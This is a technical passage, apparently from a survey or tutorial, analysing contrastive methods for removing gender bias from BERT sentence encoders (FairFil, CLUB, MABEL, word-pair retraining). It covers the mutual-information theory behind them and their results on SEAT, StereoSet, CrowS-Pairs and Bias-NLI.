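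According to Wu and colleagues, altered copies of images help only if two different images can produce the same copy. Cropping can do this because two photographs may contain the same patch of grass, and it accounted for most of the benefit in their experiments. Mirroring an image or removing its color did no better than leaving it unaltered. A gender swap resembles mirroring because it rarely turns two different sentences into the same one, so it probably teaches an encoder little about which sentences have similar meanings. Debiasing methods can still work because they start from an encoder that has already learned about meaning in pretraining.

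### Mutual information and its ceiling

Cheng and colleagues explain FairFil's loss in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is 0. If each determines the other exactly, the mutual information equals the entropy $H(X)$, which measures how uncertain $X$ is. The entropy of $n$ equally likely values is $\log n$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

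Van den Oord and colleagues showed that if $L$ is the average InfoNCE loss, then

$$I(X;Y)\geq\log N-L$$

Lowering the loss therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information. But the loss cannot be negative, so this minimum can never exceed $\log N$. For a batch of 128 that limit is 4.85 nats, as Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) note in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. The true mutual information can be much higher. If FairFil's 183,060 training sentences were all different and equally likely, and each sentence's encoding identified its copy, it would be $\log 183{,}060\approx12.1$ nats.

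Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved that InfoNCE underestimates mutual information even when its ceiling is at or above the true value. If the true value is 2 bits, the estimate is at most about 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. They also devised a modified loss that estimates mutual information much more accurately, but the encodings it produced were no more useful for other tasks.

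Tschannen and colleagues found that more accurate estimates of mutual information can come with worse encodings. They split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, trained encoders to match the halves, and tested how well a simple classifier could recognize the digit from the encoding of the top half. With the most flexible critic, which took both encodings as a single input, the classifier barely beat the 85% accuracy it achieved on the raw pixels. Simpler critics did clearly better, although they captured less of the mutual information according to one of the two estimators. Trained critics also have practical problems. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) warns that a related family of mutual information estimates can make training unstable and lead to collapse.

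Mutual information therefore loosely describes what contrastive training achieves, and it is a questionable reason to expect the training to remove gender.

### Why shared information can include gender

Cheng and colleagues draw the encodings of a sentence and its gender-swapped copy as two overlapping circles. The overlap represents the meaning the sentences share, and the rest represents bias. Maximizing mutual information enlarges the overlap, and the circles coincide when debiasing is perfect.

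The circles can also coincide with gender inside them, as a short derivation shows. Suppose an encoding holds the content $c$ of a sentence and one bit $b$ for gender. The swap leaves $c$ alone and changes $b$ to $1-b$. It is reversible, so either encoding determines the other exactly, and their mutual information is

$$H(c,b)=H(c)+H(b\mid c)\geq H(c)$$

Here $H(b\mid c)$ is the uncertainty about gender that remains once the content is known. An encoding that holds only the content has a mutual information of $H(c)$. Keeping gender therefore never reduces the mutual information, and increases it whenever the content doesn't determine the gender. For example, with four equally likely contents, each about a man half the time and a woman half the time, the mutual information is $\log 8\approx2.08$ nats with gender and $\log 4\approx1.39$ nats without it.

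The same thing can happen inside a batch. Suppose one batch contains both "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" as original sentences. For the original "He is a doctor", the right copy is "She is a doctor". The wrong copy is "He is a doctor", which was made from the other original. An encoder that ignores gender cannot tell these two copies apart. Now suppose the encoder instead puts a quarter of the encoding's squared length into a single number, positive for men and negative for women. A cosine critic scores the wrong copy higher because it has the same gender as the original. A trained critic can learn to reverse the sign of that number, so that opposite genders count as a match. Even the simple critic of van den Oord and colleagues can do this, since it multiplies the two encodings through a matrix of trained weights. The table compares the three cases, with no other sentences in the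 batch.

| Encoding | Critic | Score of right copy | Score of wrong copy | Loss at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gender | Cosine | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| With gender | Cosine | 0.5 | 1 | 5.01 |
| With gender | Trained, gender sign reversed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.007 |

Published work on mutual information supports the general point, though not for gender specifically. Tschannen and colleagues stress that mutual information doesn't change when an encoder transforms its input reversibly. Any encoder that discards nothing achieves the maximum, even a program that only compresses each image into a PNG file. They also trained a reversible encoder whose output was worse for recognizing digits than the raw pixels, even though its mutual information was at the maximum. *Efficiency for Free* (2024) argues similarly that, with a flexible enough network, maximizing mutual information leads to an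 encoder that gives different inputs different encodings. Debiasing instead needs a sentence and its gender-swapped copy to have the same encoding.

Contrastive training can retain information it doesn't explicitly target. In the speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues, a simple classifier could use the encodings to identify the speaker among 251 people with 97.4% accuracy. The speaker stays the same throughout a recording, so the voice helps to pick out the right candidate when some negatives come from other people. Gender changes between a sentence and its swapped copy, but always in the same way, and a trained critic can use a predictable change as well as it can use a feature that stays the same.

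It is less clear how much an encoder gains from this in practice. In a batch of varied sentences, the content is usually enough to identify the right copy, so gender adds almost nothing. Training may also discard information that the two sides share. In another experiment, Tschannen and colleagues added the same random noise to both halves of each image and started from an encoder that preserved everything, including the noise. During training, its output became harder to convert back into the input, which suggests that it was suppressing the noise, even though keeping it would have preserved more mutual information. With a trained critic, then, an encoder can keep gender but doesn't have to. Cheng and colleagues say that the contrastive loss can leave some bias behind, and they add a second loss term to remove information about the gendered words.

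### What a cosine critic removes

With a cosine critic, keeping gender raises the loss even when the other sentences in the batch are unrelated. Suppose a quarter of the encoding's squared length is again in the gender number, and there is one negative, whose content is at right angles to the original's. The original's own gender-swapped copy scores 0.75 for content minus 0.25 for gender, or 0.5. If the negative is the swapped copy of a sentence about the other gender, it has the same gender as the original and scores 0.25. The loss at temperature 0.1 is then $\log(1+e^{-2.5})\approx0.079$. Without gender, the scores would be 1 and 0, and the loss would be about 0.00005. At CCPA's settings, with the other sentences split evenly between the genders, keeping gender would raise the loss from 2.52 to about 3.05.

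Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a more general result. They call whatever stays the same between two versions of an input "content" and whatever may change "style". An encoder that minimizes the distance between the two versions, while spreading its encodings out as much as possible, retains all of the content and nothing else. This is consistent with the derivation about mutual information, because the critic here is a fixed distance and cannot learn to treat opposite styles as a match. The proof assumes that style varies continuously and that an encoding has exactly as many numbers as there are content variables, so it doesn't strictly cover a gender swap in BERT. But the key step is simple for a single bit, because an encoder that gives the male and female versions of every sentence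 the same encoding can depend only on what the swap leaves unchanged.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and at low temperatures small remnants of gender barely raise the loss. Suppose the gender number accounts for 1% of the squared length instead of a quarter. In the example with one unrelated negative, the loss at temperature 0.1 is then 0.00006, compared with 0.00005 for no gender. But the gender number would still be 0.1 or −0.1, nearly three times the typical size of the other 767 numbers in a BERT encoding, so a probe (a classifier trained on the encodings to find out what information they hold) could read it easily. Such remnants raise the loss more when the temperature is higher or the batch is larger. With 31 unrelated negatives at temperature 1, the same remnant adds about 0.02 to the loss.

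The penalty also applies only to the vectors that the critic compares. Many image methods pass each encoding through another small network before taking the cosine, then discard that network after training. In *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020) point out that this network can map two different encodings to the same output, so the similarity can be perfect while the encodings still differ. They could recover the settings of the image alterations from ordinary contrastive encodings using only linear regression, but not after they added a loss term that directly penalized changes in the encoding. A debiasing method that compared sentences through such a network could likewise remove gender from the network's output but leave it in the encoding that other programs use.

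Even perfect alignment would not guarantee encodings independent of gender, which Li and colleagues say CCPA's loss produces. Alignment removes only what the swap changes, while independence means that gender cannot be predicted from the encoding at all. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the difference on artificial data, using InfoNCE with a distance as the critic. When style was unrelated to content, a model could explain only 6% of the variation in style from the encodings. When style depended on content, and the variables within content and within style were also correlated, it could explain 80%, because the encoder had kept the content and style could be predicted from it. Similarly, a gender swap leaves the word "nurse" unchanged, so if most nurses in the text are women, a probe can still use the occupation to predict gender.

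## Filtering the output of a frozen encoder

FairFil leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small network, the filter, to modify its output. The filter takes a sentence's encoding and returns a new encoding, so it does not need BERT's original training text. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the filter more than halved BERT's average SEAT effect. They did not test whether a classifier could still predict gender from the filtered encodings.

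### The filter and its training

The filter is a single layer that multiplies the encoding by a matrix of trained weights, adds a constant to each resulting number and sets negative numbers to zero. If the new encoding has 768 numbers, like BERT's own, the filter has about 590,000 parameters, or 0.5% of BERT's 110 million. Cheng and colleagues criticise Sent-Debias for treating bias as linear, but their own filter is also linear except for the cut-off at zero. It is more flexible mainly because training can adjust the whole matrix, whereas Sent-Debias only removes a few directions from the encoding.

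Let $E$ stand for BERT and $f$ for the filter, so that the filtered encoding of a sentence $x$ is $d=f(E(x))$. Training repeats five steps on batches of 128 sentences:

1. Find a gendered word in each sentence and look up its vector $w$ in BERT's input table, which holds one fixed vector per word.
2. Make the gender-swapped copy $x'$, and run both sentences through BERT and the filter to get $d$ and $d'$.
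3. Compute the InfoNCE loss from $d$ and $d'$, with a trained two-layer network as the critic.
4. Train a helper network to predict $w$ from $d$, and use it to estimate how much information $d$ holds about $w$. This estimate is the CLUB term.
5. Adjust the filter and the critic to lower the combined loss.

Apart from a constant, the combined loss is

$$L=L_{\text{InfoNCE}}+\beta\,I_{\text{CLUB}}$$

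where $\beta$ sets the weight of the CLUB term. Ten passes through the 183,060 training sentences amount to about 14,300 updates.

### The CLUB term

InfoNCE gives a guaranteed minimum for mutual information. That helps when the goal is to raise mutual information, but not when the goal is to lower it, because the true value can be far above the minimum. Lowering it calls for an upper bound. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed one a year before FairFil:

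$$I_{\text{CLUB}}=\mathbb{E}_{p(d,w)}\big[\log p(w\mid d)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p(d)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(w)}\big[\log p(w\mid d)\big]$$

The first part measures how well an encoding predicts the gendered word in its own sentence. The second measures how well it predicts the gendered word in a randomly chosen sentence. If the encoding holds no information about the word, the difference between the two is zero.

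Suppose the gendered word is equally likely to be "he" or "she", and the encoding indicates the correct one with 90% probability. The first part is $0.9\log0.9+0.1\log0.1\approx-0.325$, and the second is $0.5\log0.9+0.5\log0.1\approx-1.204$. CLUB is their difference, 0.879 nats, while the true mutual information is $\log2-0.325\approx0.368$ nats.

CLUB is never below the true mutual information because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The second part therefore cannot exceed $\mathbb{E}[\log p(w)]$, and replacing it with $\mathbb{E}[\log p(w)]$ gives exactly the mutual information. Cheng and colleagues prove that CLUB equals the mutual information only when $d$ and $w$ are independent.

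This proof assumes that $p(w\mid d)$ is known. In FairFil it is unknown, so the helper network supplies an approximation, $q(w\mid d)$, and the guarantee no longer holds automatically. The error is

$$I_{\text{CLUB}}-I=\text{KL}\big(p(d)p(w)\,\|\,q\big)-\text{KL}\big(p(d,w)\,\|\,q\big)$$

Here $q$ is short for $p(d)\,q(w\mid d)$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q$ equals the distribution it is compared with and grows as the match gets worse. The estimate is an upper bound if $q$ fits the real pairs of encodings and words at least as well as it fits randomly matched pairs.

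In the example, a helper network that always gives "he" and "she" equal probability produces an estimate of zero, even though the encoding predicts the word with 90% accuracy. A network that gives 60% probability to the word the encoding indicates produces an estimate of 0.162, which is still too low. The estimate exceeds the true value only when that probability is above about 72%. According to *CLUB*, when the estimate is too low, it is off by less than the helper network's own error, so a good network keeps the shortfall small.

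Later work sometimes overlooks this condition. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) applies CLUB to reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. The paper states that the bound holds for any learned distribution, but the network with equal probabilities is a counterexample.

Cheng and colleagues tested CLUB on artificial data whose true mutual information they knew, and the estimates generally stayed above the true value. Their helper network predicted a normal distribution (a bell curve), which suited that data. FairFil's helper network does the same, but the word list contains only a few dozen different vectors, which a bell curve cannot match exactly. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply, though the term can still work as a penalty. If the bell curve treats each number in the word vector separately,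 the term for a batch of $N$ sentences simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left\lVert\frac{w_j-\mu(d_i)}{\sigma(d_i)}\right\rVert^2-\left\lVert\frac{w_i-\mu(d_i)}{\sigma(d_i)}\right\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\mu(d_i)$ is the predicted word vector and $\sigma(d_i)$ is the uncertainty of each of its numbers. The filter lowers the penalty by making the prediction no closer to the sentence's own gendered word than to those of other sentences.

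The penalty can remove more than gender. "Father" and "he" have the same gender but different vectors, so the penalty also discourages the filter from recording that a sentence is about a parent. If "nurse" usually appears with "she" in the training text, the penalty discourages keeping the occupation too. The InfoNCE loss encourages the filter to keep content, because content helps match each sentence with its gender-swapped copy.

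*A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida, 2021) found that this balance is hard to strike. Colombo and colleagues used 160,000 tweets to train encoders for a classification task, with a CLUB penalty on information about race. They then trained a new classifier to predict race from the encodings, with chance at 50%. With a small penalty, the race classifier was right about 60% of the time, and the encoder lost almost no accuracy on its main task. With a larger penalty, the race classifier fell to about chance, but the encodings kept few features useful for the task. They found no result between these two. Their own estimator, which corrects for the helper network's error, brought the race classifier down to chance and lowered task accuracy by 5%. FairFil penalises word vectors and leaves the encoder fixed,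 so it might not show the same jump.

### Results on SEAT and on other tasks

Cheng and colleagues measured the absolute SEAT effect on pretrained BERT, and again after fine-tuning it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 task).

| SEAT test | BERT | Sent-Debias | FairFil without CLUB | FairFil | BERT, fine-tuned | FairFil, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
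| Career/family, names | 0.477 | 0.096 | 0.218 | 0.182 | 0.036 | 0.218 |
| Career/family, gender terms | 0.108 | 0.437 | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.377 |
| Mathematics/arts, gender terms | 0.253 | 0.194 | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.219 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics/arts, names | 0.254 | 0.194 | 0.101 | 0.082 | 1.153 | 0.099 |
| Science/arts, gender terms | 0.399 | 0.075 | 0.218 | 0.204 | 0.103 | 0.127 |
| Science/arts, names | 0.636 | 0.540 | 0.320 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.005 |
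| Average | 0.354 | 0.256 | 0.179 | 0.150 | 0.291 | 0.182 |

On pretrained BERT, FairFil reduced measured bias on all six tests, although Sent-Debias did better on two. The results after fine-tuning are much less convincing. Measured bias rose on four of the six tests, and the average effect fell mainly because the effect on one test dropped from 1.153 to 0.099. Without that test, the average would have risen from 0.118 to 0.198. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and on QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question. The average effect fell from 0.181 to 0.120 on CoLA and from 0.365 to 0.222 on QNLI, but measured bias rose on two of the six tests in each case.

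One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes BERT while the filter stays fixed. The filter then receives encodings unlike those it learned to modify.

With fine-tuning, the filter reduced task performance only slightly. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6% on SST-2, compared with 89.1% for Sent-Debias, and from 91.3% to 90.8% on QNLI. The CoLA score fell from 57.6 to 56.5. However, fine-tuning lets BERT compensate for what the filter removes. He et al. built their own version of FairFil, without the CLUB term, and trained simple classifiers on its encodings without changing BERT or the filter. In this test, the filter lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 87.0% to 81.9%, and the average over seven tasks from 83.7% to 80.6%. The filter therefore seems to discard more content than is apparent after fine-tuning.

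FairFil doesn't need much text. Cheng and colleagues trained it on fractions of a set of 13,750 Wikipedia sentences, five times per fraction. Even with a fifth of the sentences, FairFil reduced bias more than Sent-Debias, and more data made the results better and more consistent.

### What the contrastive term contributes

The InfoNCE term alone lowers the average effect on pretrained BERT from 0.354 to 0.179, which is about 86% of the total reduction. Adding CLUB lowers it by another 0.029, which could be chance. When He and colleagues trained their version three times, individual SEAT test results had standard deviations of up to 0.147. If the six tests vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.04.

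It is less clear why the InfoNCE term helps, since with a trained critic it doesn't force the filter to discard gender. Training may discard it anyway, but the filter could also keep gender and store it separately from other information. Suppose one number in the filtered encoding holds gender, the others hold the topic, and the gender number is zero for sentences about science. SEAT would then find no association, because the science sentences are equally close to "This is he" and "This is she", but a probe could still tell those two sentences apart every time.

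A probe trained on the filtered encodings could distinguish between these explanations, but Cheng and colleagues didn't train one, and SEAT was their only measure of fairness. They also plotted the encodings in two dimensions and found "he" and "she" at more equal distances from words for various concepts. Like SEAT, the plot shows associations with gender, not whether gender can be recovered from the encodings. The results support the claim that FairFil weakens the associations SEAT measures, but not the claim that it removes gender from BERT's encodings.

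### Why the filter damages word prediction

BERT predicts a hidden word by passing the vector at that position to a final set of layers, the prediction head, which turns it into a probability for each word. He et al. put their filter between BERT and the head to run StereoSet. The LM score, which measures language ability, fell from 84.17 to 44.85. They attribute the drop to training the filter without the head.

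The head learned to use BERT's numbers in a particular arrangement, but the filter's loss doesn't penalize changing it. For example, if the filter swapped the first and second numbers of every encoding, a trained critic could adapt and the loss would stay the same, but the head would use the wrong number in both places. The filter also learned from vectors for whole sentences, while the head takes vectors for individual words.

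Subtracting a gender direction from the encodings leaves the rest of their arrangement intact, and Sent-Debias, which uses this method, has an LM score of 84.20, almost the same as BERT's. Retraining the encoder can cause the same damage as a filter. When He and colleagues trained MABEL without its word-prediction loss, its LM score fell from 84.6 to 55.8.

Cheng and colleagues designed FairFil for sentence encodings, so this failure doesn't affect its intended use. But because of it, the filtered model's near-ideal stereotype scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are little evidence of fairness. Training a new head on the filtered vectors might restore word prediction and make these tests informative.

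### Later filters

Researchers still develop filters for frozen encoders, but some recent ones do more harm than good. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested several on CLIP, an encoder for images and text. Their hardest test was to classify vehicles in pictures where the background and a nearby object were both misleading. A simple classifier on the unfiltered encodings was right 38.7% of the time on the worst-performing group of pictures. Three methods that use a language model to guess the misleading features lowered this to between 3.2% and 11.3%.

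Mertia and colleagues then gave two of the methods information about which features were misleading. Accuracy rose to 17.7% and 21.0%, still well below the accuracy with unfiltered encodings. They suggest that the directions for the background and the object overlap, so removing one leaves only part of the other. Their own filter is a single linear map that pushes apart similar pictures from different classes and pulls together dissimilar pictures from the same class. They report 81.2% accuracy on the worst group. Unlike FairFil, however, the method needs the correct class of every training picture, so each new task requires a new filter.

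### Retraining the encoder on word pairs

Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*, use gender-swapped sentences to retrain BERT itself. Their loss is the distance between the encodings of a sentence $x$ and its copy $x'$:

$$L=\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert$$

Kenneweg and colleagues use no critic, so encoding gender differently in the two sentences always raises the loss. They also have no negative examples to prevent collapse, so they alternate each debiasing step with a step on another task, such as predicting hidden words. They used 11 word pairs and 20,000 news sentences, and continued BERT's pretraining for 400,000 steps.

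To test the result, they put occupations into neutral sentences and trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the encoding how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. The table converts the probes' errors into the share of the variation in these ratings that each probe could explain, compared with always guessing the average. INLP repeatedly trains a linear gender classifier and removes the direction it uses.

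| Encodings | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76% | 91% |
| Sent-Debias | 77% | 90% |
| INLP | 20% | 89% |
| Kenneweg and colleagues | 19% | 19% |

After INLP, the linear probe can no longer detect the stereotypes but the neural network still can, as one would expect if some of the information is nonlinear. Kenneweg and colleagues didn't test FairFil. They describe it as using a comparatively small set of manually selected sentences, although its training set was about nine times the size of theirs.

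The improvement partly survived fine-tuning when Kenneweg and colleagues kept applying the loss. The share explained by the neural network fell from 64% to 3% on QNLI and from 84% to 34% on CoLA, but only from 87% to 57% on SST-2. Task accuracy fell by one to two percentage points. Applying the loss only during fine-tuning helped much less. Kenneweg and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reliably erase all gender information.

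The method's effect on occupations is surprising, because a gender swap leaves the word "nurse" unchanged. BERT may use some of the same features for the gender of pronouns and the stereotypes attached to occupations, so suppressing one would also suppress the other. Another possible explanation is that the method shrinks all the encodings, which also lowers the loss. A probe trained for a limited time may learn little from very small numbers, even when they contain the same information. Scaling all the encodings to the same length before training the probes would help show which explanation is right.

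## Choosing which sentences to pull together and push apart

FairFil and the retraining method of Kenneweg and colleagues pull a sentence towards its gender-swapped copy. MABEL (2022) instead pulls a sentence towards a second sentence that follows from it. TriCon-Fair (2025) pulls a stereotyped sentence towards a less stereotyped one and pushes it away from another stereotyped sentence. The choice matters because an encoder learns to ignore the differences between sentences that are pulled together and to represent the differences between sentences that are pushed apart. MABEL did better than FairFil on most fairness tests, even though part of its loss rewards the encoder for representing gender.

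### Entailed sentences as positives

MABEL takes its pairs from *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), whose goal was better sentence encodings, not fairness. Gao and colleagues used data for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from a first, the premise ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). For each premise, annotators had written one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *SimCSE* uses the true sentence as the positive and the false one as an extra negative.

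Gao and colleagues tested the encodings by comparing cosine similarities with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. Entailment pairs gave a rank correlation of 84.9 (out of 100), compared with 81.8 for pairs of paraphrased questions and 78.7 for machine-made paraphrases. Dropout copies, which are two encodings of the same sentence made with different random parts of the network switched off, gave 82.5. Adding the contradictions as negatives raised the entailment result to 86.2. Gao and colleagues point out that entailment pairs share fewer words than paraphrases do (an overlap of 39%, against 55% to 60%), so an encoder has to rely more on meaning to match them.

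Without gender swapping, however, contrastive training seems to make gender more prominent. *Logic Against Bias* (Luo and Glass, 2023) tested whether encodings place "The person is an aunt" closer to "The person is feminine" than to "The person is masculine". BERT's encodings did so correctly for 64% of the gendered words tested, and SimCSE's for 97%. The paper also compared sentences about 65 professions with male and female terms, using a fairness score where 100 means no preference. BERT scored 91 and SimCSE 31, which means that for an average profession, SimCSE favored one gender in about 85% of comparisons. BERT scored high partly because its encodings capture the meaning of gendered words less well.

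The entailment data did not cause this. Luo and Glass also trained BERT on similar data to read both sentences at once and output one of the three labels. This classifier scored 98 on professions because it could label both the male and the female option "neutral". Cosine similarity has no equivalent of "neutral", so one option nearly always scores higher.

### MABEL's three losses

He and colleagues collected entailment pairs with a gendered word in at least one of the two sentences. About 112,700 came from SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and about 21,500 from MNLI, which covers many genres. They swapped the gendered words in both sentences, using the same ten word pairs as CCPA plus plurals. SBERT's *Natural Language Inference*, a guide to a software library for sentence encoders, gives an SNLI example with the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis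 "Some men are playing a sport". Swapping changes "males" to "females" and "men" to "women".

Let $p_i$ and $h_i$ be the encodings of a premise and its hypothesis, $p'_i$ and $h'_i$ those of the swapped versions, and $s$ the cosine similarity. The first loss is a form of InfoNCE:

$$L_{\text{CL}}^{(i)}=-\log\frac{e^{s(p_i,h_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j\left[e^{s(p_i,h_j)/\tau}+e^{s(p_i,h'_j)/\tau}\right]}-\log\frac{e^{s(p'_i,h'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j\left[e^{s(p'_i,h_j)/\tau}+e^{s(p'_i,h'_j)/\tau}\right]}$$

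The first half asks the encoder to pick out the right hypothesis for the original premise from all the hypotheses in the batch, original and swapped. The second half does the same for the swapped premise. The second loss, the alignment loss, compares the similarity within each original pair with the similarity within its swapped version:

$$L_{\text{AL}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(s(p'_i,h'_i)-s(p_i,h_i)\big)^2$$

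where $m$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The third loss, $L_{\text{MLM}}$, is BERT's own training task of predicting hidden words. The total is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CL}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{AL}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{MLM}}$$

with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.1$. Training changes the whole encoder, but two passes through the data take less than eight hours on a single graphics processor.

### Where the losses allow or reward gender

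None of these losses directly compares a sentence with its own swapped copy. The contrastive loss treats the swapped hypothesis as a negative. For the premise about males playing soccer, "Some men are playing a sport" is the positive, and "Some women are playing a sport" is one of the sentences to push away. It is the hardest negative in the batch because it differs from the positive only in gender.

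Suppose a premise and its hypothesis have the same content. An encoder that ignores gender gives both the right hypothesis and its gender-swapped copy a similarity of 1, so each half of the loss is at least $\log2\approx0.69$. If a quarter of the encoding's squared length instead comes from a coordinate that is positive for men and negative for women, the right hypothesis still scores 1, but the swapped one scores 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, with no other sentences in the batch, each half of the loss falls to 0.007. With a cosine critic, using the swapped copy as a negative therefore rewards encoding gender this way, whereas using it as the positive would penalize it.

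The alignment loss doesn't correct this. In the example, the original and swapped pairs both have a similarity of 1, so the alignment loss is zero whether or not the encodings contain gender. The loss would be zero even if the encoder put male and female sentences in separate regions, as long as each premise were as close to its hypothesis in one region as in the other. The term can only prevent the encoder from matching sentences better for one gender. It also adds little to the total loss, just $0.05\times0.01=0.0005$ if the two similarities are 0.9 and 0.8.

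In a plot of averaged encodings by He and colleagues, MABEL moves "man" closer to "woman" and "boy" closer to "girl", and moves all four away from neutral words such as "science" and "art". SimCSE also moves gendered words away from neutral ones, but it splits male and female terms into two clusters.

A likely reason is that many entailment pairs mention gender in only one sentence. For instance, "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A person is playing an instrument". The swap changes the premise to "A woman is playing a guitar" but leaves the hypothesis unchanged, and He and colleagues keep the duplicate hypothesis out of the negatives. The loss therefore pulls both premises towards the same sentence. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.80. The effect should be similar when only the hypothesis is gendered, as in "A nurse is holding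 a baby" and "A woman is holding a baby". (This isn't strictly entailment, but annotators may assume that the nurse is a woman.) The swap adds "A man is holding a baby" as a second positive for the same premise, and the loss is smallest when the premise is equally close to both.

The contrastive loss can therefore strengthen or weaken gender information in the encodings, depending on the pair. Its overall effect has to be measured, and a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence of it. The average SEAT effect, which uses the full vectors, rose from 0.354 for BERT to 0.499 for MABEL. This doesn't contradict the plot, because the SEAT effect can be large even when "he" and "she" are close together. He and colleagues give SEAT little weight because it varies a lot between training runs and predicts other measures of bias poorly.

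### Word prediction and general ability

MABEL raised BERT's ICAT score on the gender items of StereoSet from 66.86 to 73.07, compared with 67.11 for plain CDA and 68.42 for Sent-Debias. Language ability hardly changed, so the gain came from fewer stereotyped choices. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT's score fell from 57.25 to 50.76, close to the ideal of 50. It preferred the stereotyped sentence in 133 of the 262 pairs, down from 150.

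He, Xia and colleagues report on their code page that the StereoSet gain also held for three other encoders. ICAT rose from 63.62 to 73.45 for the large version of BERT, from 59.90 to 69.68 for RoBERTa (a BERT variant trained on more text), and from 58.92 to 69.49 for the large version of RoBERTa. The RoBERTa models are still considerably biased, as they choose the stereotype 60% to 61% of the time. The released BERT version of MABEL scores 73.98, about a point above the three-run average in the paper, so differences of about a point between methods mean little.

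MABEL did about as well as BERT on GLUE, a set of language tasks that includes judging grammar, sentiment and paraphrase. It averaged 82.0 after fine-tuning, compared with 81.8 for BERT, 80.9 for FairFil and 79.4 for Sent-Debias. When He and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on NLI data first, it averaged 82.1, so MABEL's slight advantage over plain BERT may come from the NLI data.

### Bias-NLI

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test the probabilities a model assigns to words, while Bias-NLI tests its inferences between sentences. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses templates to generate more than two million sentence pairs, such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel". The correct label is always "neutral", since an accountant may or may not be a man. A model that associates accountants with men might answer "entailment"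 for this pair, and "contradiction" if the second sentence is about a woman.

The main score, fraction neutral, is the share of pairs for which "neutral" is the most probable label. Net neutral is the average probability of "neutral" across all pairs. A third score is the share of pairs for which the probability of "neutral" exceeds 0.7. The ideal value for all three is 1. He and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder on SNLI and tested it on 10,000 of the pairs.

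| Encoder | Net neutral | Fraction neutral | Probability above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.799 | 0.879 | 0.798 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.793 | 0.911 | 0.788 |
| FairFil | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| SimCSE | 0.830 | 0.951 | 0.839 |
| MABEL | 0.900 | 0.977 | 0.935 |

MABEL has the best scores, but it has already trained on entailment pairs from the same sources. He et al. included SimCSE to check whether this explains the gain. SimCSE trained on SNLI pairs without gender swapping, yet it achieved about three-quarters of MABEL's improvement in fraction neutral and less than a third at the stricter 0.7 threshold. Training on NLI data therefore seems to be enough to make "neutral" the most likely answer in most cases, while MABEL's other components make the model more confident in that answer.

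The baseline also depends heavily on the set-up. Dev and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI too, but found a fraction neutral of only 0.397.

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, object that fraction neutral counts every error as bias. If a model concludes from "The driver owns a truck" that "The man owns a truck", it may be relying on a stereotype. If it sees a contradiction between the two, it is simply wrong. Their alternative score is

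$$s=\frac{e_p+c_a+(1-n_n)}{3}$$

Here $e_p$ is the share of "entailment" answers when the gender fits the stereotype, $c_a$ is the share of "contradiction" answers when it goes against the stereotype, and $n_n$ is the share of "neutral" answers for occupations without a clear stereotype.

To compare the two scores, Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained versions of BERT on data with a fixed number of wrong labels, and varied the share of these that followed stereotypes from 0% to 100%. A good measure of bias should rise with that share. The new score had a correlation of 0.999 with it, while the score based on fraction neutral barely changed and had a correlation of −0.263. They acknowledge that such an artificial test makes a near-perfect correlation easy to achieve, but the test does show that fraction neutral can miss large differences in bias.

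MABEL answers "neutral" 97.7% of the time, so it can give a biased answer at most 2.3% of the time. For BERT the limit is 12.1%. MABEL's rate of biased answers is therefore low, but the size of its improvement over BERT is uncertain because some of BERT's errors may have had nothing to do with gender.

### WinoBias

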